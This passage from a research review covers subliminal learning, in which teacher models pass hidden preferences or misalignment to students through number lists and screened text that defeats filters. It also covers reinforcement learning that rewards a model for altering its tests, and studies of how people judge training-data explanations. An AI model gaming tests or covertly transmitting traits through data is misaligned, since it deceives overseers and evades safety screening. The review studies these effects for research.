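3. Discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

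The student often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, and it also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning. In one of Nief's experiments, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 50.4% after fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and they offered a mathematical explanation. Fine-tuning a teacher to favour cats changes its parameters slightly, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. When a student that starts from the same parameters is trained to match those numbers, its parameters move in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. For a student built from a different base model, matching the numbers may require quite different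 parameter changes.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the effect passes through a single direction in the activations, like those that Concept Influence uses. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the direction to a model with no instruction about animals was enough to pass the preference on.

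Later work has weakened the condition that the models must share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
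| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is usually much weaker. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language.

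Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In Nief's experiments, it disappeared when fine-tuning adjusted all of the student's parameters instead of a small set of added ones, known as a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time had been told it was Qwen. When the instructions called it ChatGPT, the figure fell to 19.9%. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after adjusting all the parameters, but in a much smaller model.

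### Clues that only the whole dataset contains

Showing people the influential examples would explain very little here, even if the ranking were perfect, because they would see only lists of numbers. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, so no single list matters much either. The useful explanation is that the numbers came from a model that someone had told to love cats. A provenance record could contain that fact, but a reader could not learn it from the numbers.

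A statistical comparison can sometimes find part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often each number occurred. In Pythia models, these random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, so the frequencies carried much of the signal. In OLMo models, they passed on only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters more in some models. Even in Pythia, a chart of the frequencies would show that something was unusual, but not that the numbers had anything to do with cats.

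Draganov and colleagues studied ordinary text, which gives a reader more to examine. They had teacher models with a bias, such as favouring Catholicism or the United Kingdom, write short answers to general questions, and then removed every explicit reference to the bias. Student models from other families still acquired it, and none of the filters the researchers tried reliably removed it.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for the bias in the dataset as a whole. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the list for an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the words closest to this average. For GPT-4.1's answers with a bias toward the United Kingdom, these included "telly" and "bloke".

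If they knew which model had written the data and had a clean version of it, the 20 closest terms included one related to the true topic for 97% of the datasets, and one related to a given wrong topic in 7% of cases. When they did not know which model it was, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method finds the topic of a bias but not whether the dataset favours or opposes it. The test was also fairly easy, because every answer in a dataset came from a biased teacher, whereas a real dataset might contain only a few such answers.

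Other kinds of harmful training data can also look harmless enough to pass safety screening, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

### When the model produces its own training data

In reinforcement learning, another common way to fine-tune a model, developers supply tasks but not answers. The model attempts each task several times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task. One passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A common method weights each attempt by its reward minus this average, so training pushes the model toward the successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and away from each of the others with a weight of 0.25. If the successful attempt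 passed only because the model had altered the tests, training pushes the model toward cheating.

Vetter and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning caused emergent misalignment, some with badly specified rewards and some with rewards that seemed harmless. To explain such a case, developers can show the tasks, the attempts, the rewards and the grader, which is the rule or program that assigned the rewards. Comparing high-reward and low-reward attempts at the same task can reveal what the grader rewarded. Developers have to save the attempts during training, though, because each comes from a version of the model that training soon replaces. The effect of removing one attempt and retraining is also harder to interpret than with a fixed dataset, because the slightly changed model would make different attempts from then on, which would change the rest of the data.

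The text of the attempts may not be enough to trace a behaviour without the scores. Tang and colleagues also studied a related procedure in which the student writes the text and the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. They screened the text for the target animal and associated words, but the student still acquired the teacher's preference. Much of the preference passed through the teacher's probabilities. Tokens related to the animal were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model, and the effect became much weaker when the researchers left animal names out of the scoring. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Someone who read only the student's text would find no sign of the animal preference, but might notice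 it by checking how often the animal appeared in the teacher's probabilities.

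## What people do when shown training data

An explanation can identify the right training examples and still fail if the reader doesn't notice what is important in them or know what to do about it. Researchers have tested this by giving people descriptions of datasets or lists of training examples and asking them to judge a system, decide whether to trust a prediction, or work out whether a model is flawed. Most of these studies are small, and many record people's opinions of an explanation without measuring what it helps them do.

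### Judging a system by its data

Anik and Bunt tested their dataset descriptions on 44 people in two studies. In the first, they interviewed 17 people and used the interviews to revise the descriptions. Nine of the 17 did not know about fairness problems in machine learning, and one assumed that a computer program should be fair because computers are accurate. After seeing an early version, 16 said it could affect their trust in a system.

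The second study had 27 participants. Nine had some experience of machine learning, eight had a background in computing or engineering but no such experience, and ten had neither. They read descriptions for four imaginary systems, which recommended bail decisions, recognised facial expressions, assessed university applications and identified people by their voices. The researchers gave the bail and facial expression systems data with obvious problems, such as small samples, unbalanced groups and known errors, and gave the other two fairly balanced data. The table shows the participants' median ratings.

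| What participants rated | Scale | Balanced data | Data with problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6 to 42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4 to 28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of the training | 1 to 7 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
| How well the description conveyed the data | 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant. Experience with machine learning made no significant difference to the ratings, but each group had only eight to ten people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

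Participants trusted the systems with problematic data less, but not by much. Even for those systems, median ratings of trust and fairness were above the midpoints of their scales (24 and 16). Some of the difference may have come from the systems rather than their data, because the same two systems always had the problematic data. People may be warier of a computer that recommends bail than of one that recognises voices, whatever its training data. Giving half of the participants a balanced dataset for the bail system would have separated the two effects. Nobody rated the systems without a description, so we do not know whether the descriptions raised or lowered trust overall.

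The interviews after the ratings are better evidence that the contents mattered. Of the 27 participants, 22 said their trust depended on what the description contained. One thought an error rate of 3.7% was unacceptable for facial recognition. Another was surprised that online workers had processed some of the data and would have trusted the system more without knowing this. The other five had more trust simply because an organisation had published a description. The risk is that a company could gain trust by describing a poor dataset.

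Two-thirds of the participants found the demographic information the most influential part. One said that a rejected applicant from India could check how many Indians were in the data, and might doubt the decision if they made up only 1% of it. Such a low share is a good reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that the model treats Indian applicants unfairly. Another participant looked at the sample size first, because equal numbers of men and women mean little in a sample of 100.

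Most participants (21) said the descriptions helped them judge fairness at least to some extent. Three of the six who disagreed, all with machine learning experience, wanted to know which factors affected the system's decisions, which is information a dataset description cannot provide.

### Stories, questions and detail

In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), Anik and Bunt asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system. Some read a description of its training data written as a continuous story, and others used a list of questions and answers. The format affected which problems people emphasised, how accurate their criticisms were and how useful they found the explanation.

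According to Anik's project page for *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), people who read the story connected several problems and thought about the system as a whole. Those who used the questions made more specific criticisms and felt more in control, but they looked up only what they already suspected and missed other problems. This matters for the earlier descriptions, which used questions and answers because people liked going straight to the topics that interested them.

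*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared short descriptions with detailed ones in a study of 32 people. It also tested progressive disclosure, which hides information until the reader asks for it. People who read the detailed descriptions gave higher ratings for trust, fairness and their own understanding. They preferred the detail even though it took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the effort, but it made people feel that they had learned more.

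These results seem to favour detail, but in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt warn that a detailed description may make people think they understand a system better than they do. They had tried to measure understanding by asking participants for the system's strengths and weaknesses and checking the answers for accuracy. But participants drew different conclusions from the same information and could defend them, and someone can list plausible weaknesses without understanding the system well.

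To find out whether people's confidence exceeds their understanding, researchers need to measure both. Suppose people answer ten questions about a system. After reading a short description, they expect to get seven right and get six. After reading a detailed one, they expect nine and get seven. The detail has taught them something, but they now overestimate their score by two instead of one. If researchers had asked only how well people understood the system, the detailed description would have looked like a clear success.

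Participants also read some parts of the detailed descriptions and skipped others, which could let them look for support for what they already believed. In the 2021 study, a few participants who already had strong feelings about machine learning were less receptive to the descriptions, whether they distrusted computers or thought computers were rarely wrong.

Anik and Bunt had already called for research into such side effects in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023). They now suggest adding warnings to descriptions, such as that information about a dataset cannot verify an individual prediction. They also want descriptions to offer a next step, such as inspecting part of the data, reporting a concern or asking for human review. Both suggestions are sensible, but the 2026 study tested neither.

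### Trusting a single prediction

In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues studied whether showing people influential training examples affects their decision to act on a prediction. They asked 22 people, mainly researchers and students, to imagine managing a water company's pipes. A model predicted that a pipe would fail in the next year, and the participant had to decide whether to replace it.

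The researchers trained two networks on real records of pipe failures. One was right 90% of the time and the other 55%, and participants knew the accuracy before they decided. They saw one of four displays: the ten training pipes with the highest influence scores for the prediction, the ten with the lowest, both groups, or neither. A chart compared the age, size, length and past failures of these pipes with those of the pipe in question. Each participant made 16 decisions after two practice rounds and rated their trust in each prediction from 1 to 9.

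With the accurate model, people trusted the predictions more when they saw the ten highest-scoring pipes than when they saw no pipes or only the ten lowest-scoring ones. Showing both groups also increased trust compared with showing neither. With the less accurate model, which pipes people saw, if any, made no significant difference to their trust.

So trust rose in the more accurate model. But participants had already been told each model's accuracy, so they did not have to work out from the training pipes which model was better. With only 22 participants, the study could also have been too small to detect an increase in trust in the weaker model.

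Whether the increase in trust was deserved also depends on the individual prediction. A model with 90% accuracy is wrong about ten pipes in every hundred. If seeing influential pipes raises trust equally for all hundred predictions, people will be more likely to accept the ten wrong ones too. Zhou and colleagues did not compare trust in right and wrong predictions, or check whether the displays led to better decisions about which pipes to replace. They set out to "boost user trust", so they counted a higher rating as a success whether the prediction was right or wrong.

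The choice of pipes may also have made the evidence one-sided, because a list of the highest scores may leave out the training examples that counted against the prediction.

### Looking for an unknown flaw

Researchers can test explanations more strictly by building a flaw into a model and checking whether people find it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with people who did not know what the flaw was. The test used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

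To make a model rely on a spurious feature, they added that feature to the training images of one class. In one version, all the hand X-rays of children before puberty had a hospital tag with the letters MGH. In other versions, the feature was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not.

They then checked that the model used the feature. They took images that the model had not assigned to the chosen class, added the feature, and calculated

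spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the class

If adding the tag to 200 X-rays makes the model label 180 of them as showing a child before puberty, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every feature and class. We therefore know which models people should reject when given a good explanation.

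Before involving any participants, the researchers compared the lists of influential training images for the two kinds of model. When the query X-ray had the tag, the spurious model's list contained more tagged images. For ordinary X-rays without the tag, the two models' lists did not differ significantly in how often the top images belonged to the right class. In some cases the spurious model did better on this measure, so someone using it to judge a model could mistake the flawed model for a sound one.

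The human study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious features. Participants looked at the predictions of a model that classified dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

Some people saw only the predictions. Others also saw heat maps, influential training images, or concept scores. Concept scores measure how much a model's answer depends on a feature someone named in advance, such as floppy ears. The table shows the median ratings.

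| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A useful explanation should lower the rating of the spurious model but not that of the normal one. People shown the influential training images gave a median rating of 3 to both models, whether or not they knew what to look for. In the group that knew nothing about spurious features, the images lowered both models' ratings from 4 to 3, so a study that tested only the spurious model would have made the images look useful. The images seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

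The other two explanations, heat maps and concept scores, did slightly better than Adebayo and colleagues conclude. Among people who did not know about the spurious features, each produced a one-point gap between the median ratings of the two models. The researchers say that no explanation worked for this group, because no median rating fell below 3. The gap is weak evidence of some benefit, since medians on a five-point scale are crude. People who knew about the features and saw only predictions rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain except as chance.

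Only concept scores led people to reject the spurious model, and only when they knew about the possible features. A concept score is labeled with the feature's name, so people do not have to spot the feature in a picture. But someone has to think of the feature before the method can test it.

### Why a list can hide the feature

People who already suspect that a model relies on a certain feature can check this with a list of training examples. Someone who suspects the hospital tag can choose an X-ray that has it and see whether the most influential training images have it too. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this use. They note that in earlier work where influence functions revealed a spurious feature, such as Han and colleagues' study of word overlap, the researchers knew about the feature in advance.

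A reader who doesn't already suspect the tag has to pick an X-ray that has it by luck. If 2% of the available X-rays have the tag, someone who investigates ten at random has only an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of including at least one of them. The lists for the other X-rays may look normal. Choosing wrong predictions, as Koh and Liang did in the hospital case with too few children, improves the odds only if the tag has caused some of the errors. It may cause few when the test images come from the same source as the training images, because relying on the tag then usually gives the right answer.

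The reader then has to notice the feature among everything else the X-rays share, such as hand size or image brightness, and may miss a blurred background entirely.

Finally, the reader has to realise that the feature should not matter. Adebayo and colleagues say that this requires knowledge of the subject. A radiologist would know that a hospital's initials have nothing to do with a child's bone age, but most people could not say whether a change in the background of an X-ray was medically relevant.

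People may miss a feature in training data even when they know what kind to look for. The graduate students in Pezeshkpour's study knew that the planted cues were words, but they rarely found them in a plain list of influential reviews.

The results may be worse than a developer would get in practice. Adebayo's participants could only rate a model, while a developer could spend days testing guesses on altered images. Half of the participants had never trained a model, and none faced consequences for recommending a bad one. On the other hand, the researchers' spurious features were simpler than many real ones. The COVID-19 images differed in many ways at once, with no single clear tag marking every sick patient.

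### Predicting what a model will do

Asking people to predict a model's answers to new cases tests their understanding more directly than asking them for a rating. There is little evidence on training examples. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 study of image tasks by Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen, which found that heat maps were no more effective than the training images most similar to the query.

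This is mildly encouraging for explanations that show training data, because finding similar images is simple. But similar images may not have influenced the model at all. They may still help people by illustrating the category or showing that a case is unusual. Examples can therefore help someone with a task without correctly explaining where the model's answer came from, and they can also explain it correctly without helping.

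People can also feel that they understand a model without being able to predict its output well. Adebayo and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and others in which heat maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new images.

People can predict many of a model's answers without having learned anything about the model. If a model identifies dog breeds with 90% accuracy, anyone who knows the breeds can predict 90% of its answers by giving the right breed each time. Researchers who test prediction should therefore include many of the model's mistakes and score them separately. They should also compare influential training examples with similar ones and with random ones from the same class. If random examples help just as much, people have learned nothing from the influence scores.

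### What developers want to know

Researchers have mostly designed attribution methods without asking who would use them. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) began with interviews of ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care, recruitment and self-driving cars. Six developed models, four used them, and none was familiar with training data attribution.

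*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* reports that users generally did not care about the training data. They wanted to know when to trust a system and worried about using it wrongly. One user was curious about how the system worked but had no time to look into it. Developers, by contrast, often used standard models and spent most of their effort on the data. They relied mainly on their own experience to decide what data to keep.

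Differences in setting probably explain much of why the interviewed users lacked interest while Anik and Bunt's participants were enthusiastic. Anik and Bunt paid people to read about systems, two of which affected bail and university admission. Of their 27 participants, 22 saw no need for descriptions of training data in low-stakes systems like video recommendations. The interviewed users were describing tools they used at work, where reading about training data would take time away from their tasks.

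Developers also disagreed about which training examples were worth seeing. Some wanted to see mislabeled examples or outliers. Others wanted cases similar to the query, cases that were easy for the model, or cases on the border between two classes. Their plans for acting on the examples also varied, and included removing outdated records, correcting a measurement in the wrong unit, filling in missing values and collecting more data. One participant in health care preferred correcting data to removing it, because medical data is hard to obtain.

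Nguyen and colleagues then surveyed 31 people who had developed models. They created an imitation of a debugging tool and gave each participant two errors to investigate, one from an app that identifies birds and one from a system that scores credit applications. Participants could adjust three settings and submitted the combination they found most useful:

- **The change to the training data:** removing an example, changing its label, or giving it ten times the weight.
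- **The measure of the model's response:** the loss, the probability of the correct class, or the probability of the class the model predicted.
- **The number of training examples shown:** from one to ten.

Most research on attribution estimates how removing one example changes the loss. The participants had no clear preference for removal or for the loss, and the only statistically significant preference was for seeing ten examples. Ten was the maximum, so some people might have wanted more, and choosing it had no downside, so others might have read only the first few. Wanting to see ten examples is different from wanting an estimate of their combined effect, though Nguyen and colleagues take the result as support for research on groups of examples.

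Participants' written answers show that no single kind of change was the favourite because people chose the one that matched their guess about the cause of the error. A developer who suspects a wrong label wants to know the effect of correcting it, while one who thinks the training data has too few birds of a certain kind wants to know the effect of adding more. A score for removing an example doesn't directly measure either effect. Participants also wanted explanations to be reliable and stable, which is a problem for scores that change from one training run to the next.

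The survey shows what developers would choose but not what would help them, because nobody had to repair the bird app or the credit system. A stronger study would give developers a flawed model and a fixed amount of time, vary the explanation they receive, and compare the repaired models on new data. It should include a group that receives no training examples as explanations, because experienced developers may find many problems by looking through the data themselves.

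The number of examples is a more serious problem with language models. Ten photographs of birds take a few seconds to look at, but reading ten 500-word documents to investigate one answer would take about 20 minutes. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* points out that people can read only a small selection of the influential documents, and that earlier evaluations largely ignored how to choose it. The paper proposes a score for how useful a set of documents is for explaining an answer. Researchers can calculate the score without retraining the model, so comparing selections takes little computation, but they would have to test readers to find out whether people learn more from the sets that score well.
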